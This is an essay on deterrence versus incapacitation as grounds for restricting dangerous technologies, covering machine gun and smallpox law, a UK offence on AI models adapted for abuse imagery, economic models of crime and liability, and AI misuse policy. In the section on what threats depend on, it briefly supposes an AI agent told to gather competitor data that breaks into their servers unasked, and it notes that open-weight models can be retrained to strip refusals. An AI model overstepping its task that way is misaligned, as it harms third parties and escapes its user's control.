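# Deterrence versus incapacitation as grounds for restricting dangerous technologies

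## The two grounds and whom they address

Governments can prevent harm from a dangerous technology in two broad ways, by punishing people who misuse it or by keeping it out of people's hands. US federal law does both with machine guns. Under the section of the criminal code reproduced in govinfo's *Penalties*, anyone who carries a gun during a violent or drug-trafficking crime faces at least five years in prison on top of the sentence for the crime itself. If the gun is a machine gun, the minimum rises to thirty years. A separate provision bans private possession of machine guns, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. Under that provision, prosecutors need not show that the owner hurt anyone or meant to.

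Government bodies are exempt from the federal machine gun ban, and private owners may keep or sell a registered gun that someone lawfully possessed before 19 May 1986, according to the federal regulation *Transfer and possession of machine guns* (eCFR). Outside those exceptions, possession alone is enough for a conviction. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a Pennsylvania man who was charged only with possession. Agents had found thirteen automatic weapons and a dozen unregistered silencers in his house. He argued that the constitutional right to bear arms protected him. The judges rejected that argument for the machine guns because they classed them as "dangerous and unusual" weapons, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Third Circuit Upholds Federal Machine Gun Ban, Silencer Registration Requirements* (2026).

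The thirty-year minimum is an example of general deterrence, which prevents harmful acts by threatening sanctions against anyone who commits them. The ban on possession rests on incapacitation, which prevents harmful acts by removing the ability to commit them, whatever the person or system would have chosen. Specific deterrence is narrower than either and means punishing someone so that they do not offend again. The addressee of a rule or threat is the person, company, state or AI system whose conduct it is meant to change.

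### Where the terms come from

All of these ideas come from the theory of criminal punishment. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham and the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria worked out the theory of deterrence in the eighteenth century. Bentham discussed the ideas together in manuscripts of the mid-1770s, which reached English readers only in 1830. In *The Rationale of Punishment*, he wrote that an offender can be stopped from repeating an offence by losing the power to do it, losing the wish to do it, or keeping the wish but no longer daring. He called these physical incapacity, moral reformation and intimidation. Later writers call intimidation in this sense specific deterrence. Bentham called the effect of a punishment on everyone else general prevention. He thought it the chief end of punishment, because an offender is one person while any number of others may have the same motives and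 opportunities.

This scheme changes in two respects when it is applied to technologies instead of criminals. A criminal court incapacitates a person it has just convicted, and the conviction is its evidence that the person is dangerous. (Preventive detention, which confines people because of what they might do, is the contested exception.) A legislature that bans machine guns has no particular offender to act on. It denies the weapon to everyone, including a large majority about whom it knows nothing bad.

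The other change is that the offence might never be repeated. Bentham remarked that punishing an offence that would never recur would be useless and would only add one evil to another. That case is hypothetical for burglary, but it is closer to a practical worry for a technology whose worst misuse could kill a great many people at once. A threat announced in advance might still work, but there would be no earlier punishments to make it believable, and after the event there might be little left for the example to protect.

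### Choice and means

A threat works by influencing the choice of the person it addresses. That person has to know about the rule, think it likely enough that they will be caught, have something to lose, and take all this into account when they act. The economist Gary Becker's model of crime treats this weighing as a calculation of costs and benefits, but the same conditions apply if people weigh the consequences less formally. If any condition fails, the person is as able to do harm as before.

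Incapacitation works regardless of how a person reasons. A would-be robber without a machine gun cannot fire one, however little he cares about prison. But removing the means prevents harm only if the harm depends on the thing the government removes, the removal reaches the people who would have done the harm, and they do not find a good substitute. Removing it from someone who would never have hurt anyone burdens that person without preventing any harm.

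Suppose ten thousand people would own a device if they could, and ten of them would use it to hurt someone. A threat of punishment that deters nine of the ten leaves one crime and doesn't affect the other 9,990 owners. A ban that works perfectly prevents all ten crimes but takes the device away from everyone. Many people would accept one remaining robbery so that the 9,990 could keep the device, but hardly anyone would accept one release of smallpox. US law is correspondingly strict about the smallpox virus. The statute in govinfo's *Variola virus* makes it a crime to knowingly produce, acquire, transfer or possess it, except in work that the government does or authorises.

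Real bans block access less completely than this, and they also rely on threats. The ban on machine guns, for example, carries a sentence of up to ten years. Someone willing to commit a robbery with a machine gun despite a thirty-year minimum would not obviously be deterred by ten years for owning one, so it is unclear how the ban incapacitates them.

Mostly, I think the answer has to be, from other people.

 

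Manufacturers and dealers have licences and businesses to lose, and the authorities know where to find them. When these suppliers stop selling to the public, a robber cannot buy, even if the threat of prison would not deter him. Officials also refuse applications to make or transfer new guns, and seize illegal ones. The ban deters suppliers and thereby incapacitates users. Many restrictions on technology have this mixed form, so it helps to work out whose choices a rule depends on and whose it bypasses.

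### Persons, objects and systems that act

Incapacitation can restrict a person or an object. Prison is the usual way to restrict a person, and a single sentence can both deter and incapacitate. US law prescribes life imprisonment for someone who uses a machine gun in a violent crime after an earlier conviction of that kind, which warns others and keeps the offender away from the public permanently. Restricting an object leaves people at liberty but denies them that object. Some rules fall in between, such as the federal ban on gun possession by convicted felons, which keeps an ordinary object from particular people and carries a maximum sentence of fifteen years.

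To restrict an object, a legislature has to define it. That is fairly easy for a virus or a firing mechanism and harder for software, as a recent British law illustrates. It was already a crime in the UK to make, possess or distribute images of child sexual abuse, including images generated by an AI model. But offenders had begun to take off-the-shelf image models, train them further on abuse imagery or on the likeness of a particular child, and sell the resulting models, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). These models were legal, so Parliament made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply them, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. In July 2026, the official text listed the offence as not yet in force.

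Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) prohibits any "thing" that someone has made or adapted for creating these images, which can be a program, information in electronic form or a service. Because the test is purpose, the offence does not cover a general image model that an offender could turn to the same use, and the government states that it is not aiming at AI developers. This spares many innocent users and companies, but it also means that the law removes the finished tool while the material for making another stays available. Against someone with the skill to adapt a model, the law therefore relies on the threat of prison.

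AI agents are harder to classify. They carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without anyone directing each step. For a company that uses an agent, losing access to it is like losing any other object. But measures such as cutting the agent's network connection, withdrawing its permissions or switching it off make the agent itself less able to do harm, and look more like confining a person. Developers can also retrain an agent to behave differently. Retraining is the nearest equivalent of Bentham's moral reformation, and is neither deterrence nor incapacitation.

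With AI, then, there are four kinds of addressee, and a sanction means something different for each.

- Users are the people and organisations that put an AI system to some purpose, and a sanction against them would be a fine or a prison sentence for misusing it.
- Developers are the companies and individuals that build, adapt or supply AI systems, and a sanction against them would be a fine, an order to pay damages, the loss of a licence or the prosecution of responsible managers.
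- States build AI systems or sponsor their construction, and a sanction against them would be a trade restriction, sabotage or military retaliation by other states.
- AI systems are addressees when a rule or threat is supposed to influence their own behaviour, and a sanction against them would be shutdown, retraining or the loss of access as a consequence of what they had done.

A restriction can address the same person as both developer and user. The British offence, for example, covers both roles of someone who adapts an image model at home for private use. Another UK provision, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply tools for creating fake intimate images, so it targets the supply side.

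The entry for AI systems lists shutdown as a sanction, whereas it appears above as a form of incapacitation. The physical act is the same, but it counts as a sanction only if the prospect of it changes what the system does beforehand. If the prospect makes no difference, shutdown incapacitates the system without deterring it.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a technology or AI system can do, and propensity is what an AI system tends to do with that capability. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) roughly defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. A model may therefore be able to instruct someone in developing a bioweapon and still not do so.

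Removing a capability is incapacitation. Deterring an AI system, if that is possible, would have to work on its propensity. When a person uses a model to do harm, the model supplies the capability but the intention is the person's. A model with an excellent propensity might refuse to help, but propensities can shift with circumstances. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, to move the model along a scale from −3 to +3 on traits such as risk aversion. To the extent that instructions can do this, a reassuring result under one set of them is weak evidence about behaviour under another.

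A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it more broadly, to include specialised models and the agents and robots that developers build on them, and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training computation. Under that definition, the boundary moves as the technology improves and as systems gain new tools and permissions. A moving boundary is a sensible way to describe the technology but is awkward to use in law. A model can drop out of the frontier category within a year or two because better ones have appeared, even though it keeps all the abilities that once worried people, whereas a gun that counted as a machine gun in 1986 still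 counts as one.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its output, are public, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can close a misuser's account or withdraw the model entirely. Once the parameters are public, the developer can do neither, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. A government relying on incapacitation must therefore act before release, when it can keep the capability from everyone by restricting a single company. Afterwards, it is left mainly with threats against users, and perhaps with controls on the hardware.

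### Where the two sides part

People who would rather punish misuse and people who would rather restrict access to dangerous technologies disagree, among other things, about whether those subject to the rules respond to sanctions. A large company with assets and a legal department plausibly does, at least to some degree. Someone who expects to die in an attack may not, and it is unclear what it would mean for an AI system to respond to a threat. The two sides also disagree about whether removing access prevents the harm, since a determined person may find a substitute or already have a copy.

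A law that singles out the most capable models works only as well as capability predicts harm, and capability itself is difficult to measure. Current tests cannot rule out that a system has a given harmful capability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

The remaining disagreement is about whether a government may burden people who have done nothing wrong. Evidence about how many such people there are and how much they lose is relevant. But even a ban that worked perfectly would take the device from the 9,990, and someone would have to justify that to them.

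## The case for punishing misuse and leaving the technology available

The argument for leaving dangerous things in private hands and punishing their misuse is about as old as the theory of deterrence. In *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), Beccaria compared laws against carrying weapons to taking fire away from people because it burns. He wrote that such laws disarm only people who have no crime in mind, since anyone bold enough to break the most important laws will hardly respect a minor one that is easier to break unnoticed. This objection is weaker against a ban enforced through manufacturers and dealers.

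Beccaria thought it better to prevent crimes than to punish them, and he expected clear laws, education and quick, reliable punishment to prevent them. He argued that forbidding harmless acts because they might lead to crimes would only create new crimes, and that a legislator who took the idea seriously would have to deprive people of the use of their senses. Bentham's first rule of proportion, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, is that a punishment must be at least enough to outweigh the profit of the offence.

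### What an offence has to cost

Gary Becker built a model around the same comparison in *Crime and Punishment*, an article of 1968 that reappeared in a 1974 collection. He assumed that a person commits an offence if the utility he expects from it exceeds what he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. Offenders have the same basic motives as other people, on this view, but face different costs and benefits. If Y is the gain from an offence, f the penalty in money terms and p the probability of conviction, the expected utility of offending is

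p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is the value that the person puts on a sum of money. A risk-neutral person values a gamble at its average payoff, so for him the expression reduces to Y − pf. The product pf is the expected sanction. If he has nothing better to do with his time, he offends when the gain is larger than that.

Suppose a man can make $200,000 by using an AI model to imitate a finance director's voice and talk a company into a transfer, with a one in ten chance of being caught and convicted. A penalty of $1 million has an expected cost of only $100,000, so he goes ahead. To deter him, the penalty, including any money he has to give back, must exceed $2 million. If the chance of conviction were one in two, a penalty above $400,000 would be enough, and if it were one in a hundred, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million. If he could earn $50,000 honestly in the same time,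 the threshold at a one in ten chance would drop from $2 million to $1.5 million.

The penalty can be a prison term instead of a fine. Becker converted a prison term into money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value the prisoner places on lost freedom and on things he can no longer buy. The same sentence is therefore usually a bigger threat to someone with a good salary than to someone without one.

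### Catching more people or punishing them harder

Many combinations of p and f produce the same expected sanction, but some cost society more than others. Becker looked for the combination that minimises the total loss from crime, which he wrote as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

Here O is the number of offences, D the net damage they do, and C the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the cost of the punishments. For fines b is roughly zero, because somebody else receives what the offender loses. For prison b is above one, because taxpayers pay for the guards on top of what the offender loses. Eliminating the last offences would usually cost more than the damage they do, so the model implies an "optimal amount of crime", as Fleury (2019) calls it in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*.

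Raising p, the probability that an offender is caught and convicted, requires paying for police, judges and juries, whereas a legislature can double a fine at almost no cost. If offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy in the model is therefore to catch very few of them and punish those few very severely. That policy would be tempting for AI misuse that is hard to trace, because enacting a harsh sentence costs much less than training investigators.

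Beccaria advised the opposite, because he thought that a moderate punishment people were sure of made a stronger impression than a terrible one they hoped to escape. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly agreed. In his model, offenders who respond more to a rise in the probability of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in the penalty must like taking risks. With such offenders, the loss to society is generally smallest when both the probability and the penalty are moderate, and a government can't simply swap one for the other.

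Extreme penalties can also eliminate marginal deterrence, the economists' term for the extra discouragement that comes from punishing a worse act more heavily. It disappears when the penalties are the same. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the example of a thief who would lose his hand for stealing five dollars, and so might as well steal five thousand. Beccaria had earlier made the same point about a legal code that imposed death both for killing a pheasant and for killing a man. US gun penalties leave room for marginal deterrence, since the minimum sentence is much higher for a robber who brings a machine gun than for one who brings an ordinary gun.

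Marginal deterrence gives supporters of this position a reason to distrust heavy penalties for possession. Someone who already faces a long sentence for keeping a forbidden model on his computer has less to lose by using it. Marginal deterrence also exposes a weakness in relying on punishment, because once an act carries life imprisonment, the law has no heavier sentence for killing a thousand people instead of one. Stigler noted that the state pursues larger crimes more tenaciously, which raises the probability of conviction. The expected sanction can therefore keep rising for a while after the sentence reaches its maximum, but not in proportion to the number of deaths.

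### Why leave the capability alone

The model so far covers how to punish, so it takes further arguments to show that governments should punish misuse instead of restricting access. The most obvious is that lawful uses survive. In the earlier example of ten thousand would-be owners of a device, the threat of punishment places no burden on the 9,990 harmless ones beyond their share of the police budget. Stigler complained that enforcement agencies tend to overlook the burdens they impose on the people they regulate, and any rule that restricts ownership deliberately places such burdens on innocent people.

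The losses from restricting a technology can be hard to see in advance. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software, arguing that it would help criminals communicate out of reach of the police. It imposed export controls, proposed that manufacturers build in a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the government had succeeded, nobody could have counted the businesses that never started. This example favours deterrence, though restrictions that later looked wise would support the case for incapacitation.

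A government that punishes misuse also doesn't have to predict who is dangerous, because it acts only against people who have already committed an offense. To keep a device from dangerous people, it would have to identify them beforehand or treat everyone as dangerous. Suppose officials screen the ten thousand with a test that is right nine times out of ten, both for the harmless and for the ten who would hurt someone. They correctly refuse nine of the ten but also refuse 999 harmless people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those refused would have hurt anyone. A much better test would help, but it would be hard to develop because few would-be offenders cooperate with researchers.

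### Hart on choosing and planning

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made an argument that does not depend on how well threats work. In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, he asked why criminal law excuses people who acted by mistake, under coercion, while unconscious or while insane. Bentham had answered that a threat could not have influenced them, so punishing them would be wasted suffering. Hart called this the economy of threats. He objected that even if a threat is useless against an insane person, punishing him could still frighten others, including people who now take a chance on faking an excuse. A state that cared only about making its threats effective might do better to abolish excuses. Hart thought most people would regard this as a real sacrifice, and he wanted to explain what would be sacrificed.

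He proposed thinking of criminal law as a "choosing system", in which people can find out in general terms the penalties for certain acts and then decide whether to commit them. He compared it with the law of wills, contracts and marriages, which lets people settle part of their future by choice and rely on the result. Courts set aside a contract that someone signed by mistake or under threat because it doesn't express a real choice. If criminal law had no excuses, anyone could go to prison for accidentally colliding with a stranger. People could no longer predict from their own characters and intentions whether they would go to jail, their choices would have less influence on what happened to them, and some would be punished without having had the satisfaction of committing the crime.

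Hart wrote about excuses, so applying his argument to technology extends it. The threat of punishment for misuse gives the owner of a dangerous device a reason not to misuse it, but leaves the decision to him. If the government takes the device away, he no longer has that decision to make. People who value being treated as capable of choosing lose something as a result, even if they would always have chosen well.

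This step is only partly justified, though, because a published ban on possession is also a rule that people can look up and plan around. It removes one option from everybody, but nobody is punished unexpectedly as long as the courts still accept the usual excuses. Hart's argument is therefore stronger against restrictions that people cannot foresee or challenge, such as an official's unexplained refusal of a licence, than against a clear statute. Hart also accepted that excuses probably make threats less effective, but thought the protection they give was worth it. Leaving a technology available has a similar drawback because some people will choose to do harm with it, and how serious that drawback is depends on how much harm one of them can do.

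### Rules for uses and rules for models

In AI policy, supporters of this position usually argue that law should regulate how people use models and not the models themselves. A rule about uses covers acts such as defrauding a company or breaking into a network, while a rule about models applies whatever the users intend, for example by requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model. A bank can use a model to write a warning to its customers, and a criminal can use the same model to forge that warning. A penalty for fraud affects only the criminal, whereas a restriction on the model also affects the bank.

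In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute any information on the internet about how to make bombs. Her proposal would have restricted even chemistry teachers and novelists. Congress eventually moved from restricting the information to punishing its misuse, passing a version that covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions.

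Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, recount this episode in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They have argued elsewhere that AI is a "normal technology" whose economic effects will spread slowly, as those of earlier inventions did. The essay is a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts much of that argument but thinks AI's dangers are different. New abilities can emerge that even the developers did not expect, and Thompson thinks this justifies "extraordinary" government action, including rules that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

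Kapoor and Narayanan treat extraordinariness as a matter of degree, with three factors that raise it:

- The intervention is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate and not harm that has already occurred.
- It limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A restriction on what AI companies may release burdens toolmakers, and cuts off the public, in order to stop a small number of misusers.
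- It bypasses the normal process of government through emergency declarations, executive orders or other unilateral action.

An intervention can count as extraordinary without having all three features, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Precaution needs a stronger justification than a response to proven harm because the government is restricting people without clear evidence that the harm will happen, or will happen in the way it predicts. The justification must be stronger still if a less restrictive measure could deal with the same risk. A licensing law that a legislature had debated and passed would avoid the objection about process, but the other two objections would still apply.

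Kapoor and Narayanan's practical argument is that restriction will not last. Nuclear non-proliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was enforceable up to a point because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The main techniques are public, and they estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To delay the spread of capabilities for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable models on developers' own servers. It would then face the same demand with every new digital technology. The argument depends heavily on the estimate of a few months, for which the essay offers no measurement. If developers can withhold a particular dangerous skill for several years, restriction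 achieves much more than Kapoor and Narayanan allow.

Kapoor and Narayanan instead recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their model is computer security, where programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed unaided human experts for years. These programs are free to download, and defenders have used them to fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to extend that kind of protection to schools, hospitals and power grids, which mostly lack it. They also propose better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials to protect against biological attacks.

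None of these measures punishes anyone, so the essay supports leaving the technology available but gives little support to the other half of the deterrence position, which relies on sanctions. Some of its proposals would also remove the means of attack. Screening DNA orders, for example, is meant to keep a would-be attacker from getting what he needs, whether or not the threat of prison deters him. The disagreement with Thompson is therefore partly about whether to restrict access to the model or to laboratory supplies.

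Kapoor and Narayanan also concede a good deal:

- AI does pose misuse risks, and an attacker does not have to wait for the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology.
- Precaution is sometimes justified.
- Testing models before release, under voluntary commitments, is a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare if governments did it well. Export controls on chips are modest too, and reasonable people can disagree about them.
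- Restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run.
- Earlier changes in computer security were painful. For a time, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines, and government action might plausibly have reduced the damage.
- AI could give attackers the advantage again, and poorly defended hospitals, schools and small public bodies would then be at real risk.
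- The US government has so far done little to build resilience and is not good at the kind of coordination it requires.

The last of these damages their case most. A less restrictive alternative makes precaution harder to justify only if somebody carries it out, and by their own account nobody has done so on the necessary scale.

### What the threat depends on

Like any other threat, punishment for misuse depends on people knowing the rule, facing a fair chance of being caught, having something to lose and being willing to weigh it. Bentham, as Hart recounts, excluded from punishment cases in which the law was not properly public or the person did not know what he was doing. AI agents make it more common for people not to know what they are doing. A business owner might tell an agent to collect data on competitors without realising that it will break into their servers to do so. He never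 decides to commit the crime, so the penalty for hacking cannot deter him, though a penalty for carelessness might make him supervise the agent better.

The probability of conviction, p, depends on identifying offenders, and when p is low the required penalty becomes absurdly large. If the police catch one voice-cloning fraudster in a thousand, the penalty must exceed $200 million to outweigh the $200,000 gain. By Stigler's formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, someone who commits ten frauds with a one-in-ten risk each time has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one conviction, but a person who plans a single catastrophic act runs the risk only once. Developers can keep records of what customers do on their servers, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no such record, and catching that person may require much wider surveillance. As a precedent, Kapoor and Narayanan's essay on extraordinary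 intervention links the terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite to the growth of FBI surveillance. Leaving a technology available may therefore reduce its lawful users' privacy, which advocates of deterrence don't always take into account.

The example also assumed that the fraudster had $2 million to lose. If he has only $20,000, a fine above that amount adds no deterrence, an objection that supporters of restriction emphasize. The threat of prison provides some of the missing deterrence for people who value their freedom.

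Deterrence requires people to weigh the threat of punishment, but this requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. *'Hard AI Crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) discusses a standard objection to the economic theory of crime, that people are not as rational as it supposes. But Becker did not assume perfect knowledge or instant calculation, only that the number of offences falls as conviction becomes likelier or punishment heavier. Hart observed that most people obey the law without weighing the penalty against the gain. The sanction assures them that the minority who would otherwise break the law will have a reason not to. Deterrence has to work on that minority, and for some technologies the minority that matters may be one person who wants the result more than he fears any sentence.

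A company that sells access to a model meets all these conditions better than most of its customers do, but a policy of punishing misusers and sparing toolmakers threatens the customers instead. Many of them, including ordinary businesses and perhaps most fraudsters, have enough to lose that the threat can deter them. An anonymous user who runs an open-weight model and has no money can be punished only with prison, and only if someone finds him.

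## The case for restricting a capability before anyone misuses it

A fraudster with only $20,000 to lose illustrates a common problem in accident law. Courts make people pay for harm only after it has happened, and can take only what those people own. Safety regulators act earlier, by requiring a factory to fit a valve or refusing to let it open. In the 1980s, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when each approach does better.

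Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared the two on four points:

- Knowledge of the risk. Liability leaves decisions about precautions to the people who run the activity, which is an advantage if they understand it better than officials do. AI developers usually know their own models best, though a government may know more about who is trying to build a weapon.
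- Ability to pay. The threat of a lawsuit weakens if the harm could exceed what the defendant owns.
- The chance of escaping suit. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or so many people may each lose a little that nobody finds it worthwhile to sue.
- Administrative cost. Courts look into precautions only after an accident, whereas inspectors have to check people who never cause one. Shavell, in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, later showed that this gives a built-in saving to negligence, the rule under which an injurer pays only if he was careless.

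*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* concludes that liability suits typical accidents between individuals, while hazards to health and the environment call for direct constraints. A driver who hits a cyclist is easy to identify and usually has insurance. A company whose chemicals seep into the groundwater may have closed by the time anyone falls ill. AI can cause both kinds of harm. Bad tax advice from a chatbot resembles the car accident, but a model that helps someone make a pathogen could do more damage than any defendant could pay for, and investigators might never learn which model was used.

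Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put most of this comparison into symbols. Someone spends x on care, which reduces the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × h. But a person with assets y, whose victims sue with probability q, minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If q is below one or y is below h, he takes too little care. Regulation has a different defect. A regulator who cannot tell one company from another sets a single standard that suits the average risk, so it is too strict for safe companies and too lax for dangerous ones.

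Shavell found that it is usually best to combine regulation with liability, setting a fairly modest safety standard for everyone and using liability to make riskier companies take more care than the standard requires. But if the chance of being sued is low enough, or a company's assets are small enough, liability adds nothing and regulation should be used alone. People who favour restricting dangerous AI capabilities think this is true of the worst harms.

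### A precaution that does not pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, called someone judgment-proof if they could not pay in full for the harm they might cause.

A hypothetical AI company has assets of $1 billion. For $5 million, it could take a precaution that removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of its model causing $100 billion of harm. The precaution is worth $10 million to society, twice its cost. But the company could never pay more than $1 billion, so the precaution reduces its expected liability by only $100,000. Even careful managers who weigh costs and benefits as the economic theory of deterrence assumes would therefore decline it.

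The company would need at least $50 billion at stake before the precaution paid for itself. A developer's market value might exceed that, but much of it could reflect investors' hopes for future profits, which might not survive the disaster. The company's incentive also depends on whether victims can trace the harm. If they had only an even chance of proving whose model was responsible, even a company that could pay the full $100 billion would expect to save just $5 million by taking the precaution. That is no more than the precaution costs, so the company would have no reason to prefer it.

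The problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, which makes an injurer pay however careful he was. Suppose a different precaution costs $4 million and halves the risk, a reduction worth $5 million to society. Under strict liability, the company would take it only if it had at least $80 billion to lose. Under negligence, $40 billion would be enough, because a careful company owes nothing even if the disaster happens. A company with $1 billion has far too little at stake to take the precaution under either rule.

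Low assets also distort a firm's decision to enter a business. Shavell described an electric utility with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage, only because it could lose no more than its assets.

He found a drawback in every remedy. A rule that only companies with some minimum of assets may operate would shut out some that could easily cover the expected harm, though not the worst case. Courts can hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary, which helps if the parent has money and controls the subsidiary. The threat of prison can influence people who have little money to lose, but prisons are expensive. A regulator can order a precaution if it knows which one is needed. But companies that comply still don't pay for the remaining risk, so too many may enter the business.

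A legislature could also fine the company for omitting the precaution, whether or not anything went wrong. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, pointed out that the fine then only has to match the expected harm, which in the example is $10 million, an amount the company can afford. To set the fine correctly, the authority would have to know the probability of a disaster, which is largely guesswork if one has never happened. But such a fine is still deterrence, so the judgment-proof problem means that the law has to act before the harm occurs, but not necessarily that it has to take the capability away.

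### When restraint is worth its cost

The argument for removing a capability in advance applies to people whom no penalty would deter or whom the police would probably never find. Shavell modelled incapacitation in 1987 and restated the model in 2003. His examples include taking away a driving licence and closing a restaurant that might serve spoiled food. These measures work even on someone who is dying, whom the threat of a long prison sentence would not deter.

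The model assumes that threats deter no one. Each person would do some expected amount of harm per year if left free, and restraining him has a yearly cost. The state should restrain him for as long as the expected harm exceeds that cost. If neither figure changes, the state should restrain him permanently or not at all. If he becomes less dangerous with age, as many criminals do, the state should release him when the expected harm falls below the cost.

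Under deterrence, a low chance of catching offenders calls for a heavier sentence. In Shavell's model of incapacitation, that chance doesn't affect how long the state should hold someone. The state doesn't need a past offence to justify holding a person, because an offence matters only as evidence of what the person is likely to do next. Shavell added that requiring a past offence would presumably make it harder for a government to abuse its power to detain people.

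The model concerns people, but the same comparison works for objects. In the earlier example, ten thousand people want to own a device, and ten of them would use it to hurt someone. If owning it is worth $1,000 a year to each of the ten thousand, a ban costs about $10 million a year. The ban is worthwhile if the ten would otherwise do more than $10 million of harm a year, an average of $1 million each. A ban on a burglar's tool would probably fail that test, while a ban on anything that could spread smallpox would pass it easily. Nobody has to identify the ten or work out what would deter them.

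Only harm that the ban prevents should count. If five of the ten would find a substitute, the harm per person would have to exceed $2 million. The economist Isaac Ehrlich raised a related problem, replacement, about prisons. If the police lock up car thieves, new thieves may take their place to meet the demand for stolen cars. Similarly, if a government closes one supplier of a dangerous model, another may take over its customers.

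Even people who respond to threats may be cheaper to restrain than to deter. *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* (Shavell, 2014) gives an example in which people live for two periods and can commit one crime in each. A crime is worth 10 to the criminal and does harm of 100, and each period in prison costs the prisoner 20 and the state 5. If the police catch at least half of all offenders, the threat of prison deters everyone. If they catch between a fifth and a half, it deters only the young, who have two periods to lose. Below a fifth it deters nobody, but prison can still be worthwhile, because holding a young offender for both periods costs a total of 50 and prevents a second crime whose harm exceeds the criminal's gain by 90. A government that cannot afford to catch half the offenders may therefore do best to give up on deterring them and hold the ones it catches.

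The case for incapacitation should be stronger for an object than for a person, because removing an object does not depend on catching its users. This is an advantage when investigators can rarely trace AI misuse.

### Where to break the chain

People who misuse AI usually need several things besides a model, so a government has to decide what to restrict. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a "Misuse Chain" with three stages at which someone could intervene. First, a person has to acquire the necessary capabilities, which can include chemicals or convincing social media accounts as well as AI. Second, the misuse causes harm, though a defence such as an email filter may block it. Third, courts can punish the culprit afterwards and officials can change the rules. Incapacitation works at the first stage, while deterrence relies on people expecting punishment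 at the third.

Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, accept that the later stages of misuse are often the better place to intervene. A developer deciding whether to block a question about breaking into a network doesn't know if it comes from a criminal or a security tester, but the difference is much clearer once someone has used the answer. Anderljung and Hazell argue that restrictions on capabilities are justified when later measures are too weak, the potential harm is large and a targeted restriction is available.

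Nuclear weapons are an example of a technology that is hard to counter once it has spread. Defences against them are poor, and relying on the threat of retaliation risks escalation, so governments try to stop the weapons from spreading.

A tool's harm can be large relative to its benefits or large in absolute terms. Some tools, such as an app that removes people's clothes in photographs, do more harm than good, so it is an advantage if a restriction makes them worthless. The British offence covering image models made for child sexual abuse is a restriction of this kind. Other tools are beneficial overall but could still be used for something terrible. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of drug discovery software, where they think it is worth paying more for a restriction that leaves most research alone.

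To judge whether a restriction is worth it, they multiply a set of ratios. Written out, the product is

(misuses ÷ uses) × (average harm ÷ average value) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (effect on misuses ÷ effect on uses)

If the result is above one, the harm the restriction prevents exceeds the value it destroys, ignoring running costs. For a complete ban on the device with ten thousand would-be owners, the last two ratios are both one, so an average misuse must be more than 999 times as bad as an average use is good. The test that correctly classified nine out of ten people would stop 90 per cent of misusers and 10 per cent of everyone else, which lowers the threshold to 111 times. Better targeting therefore makes it reasonable to restrict technologies whose misuse is much less harmful.

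Anderljung and Hazell discuss the case of MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for new drugs and normally penalises toxicity. In 2021, two researchers set it to reward toxicity instead. Within hours, running on a 2015 MacBook, it produced more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such programs only through the developer's servers, with a filter for very toxic results, an approval process for researchers who need them, and records that could help the police.

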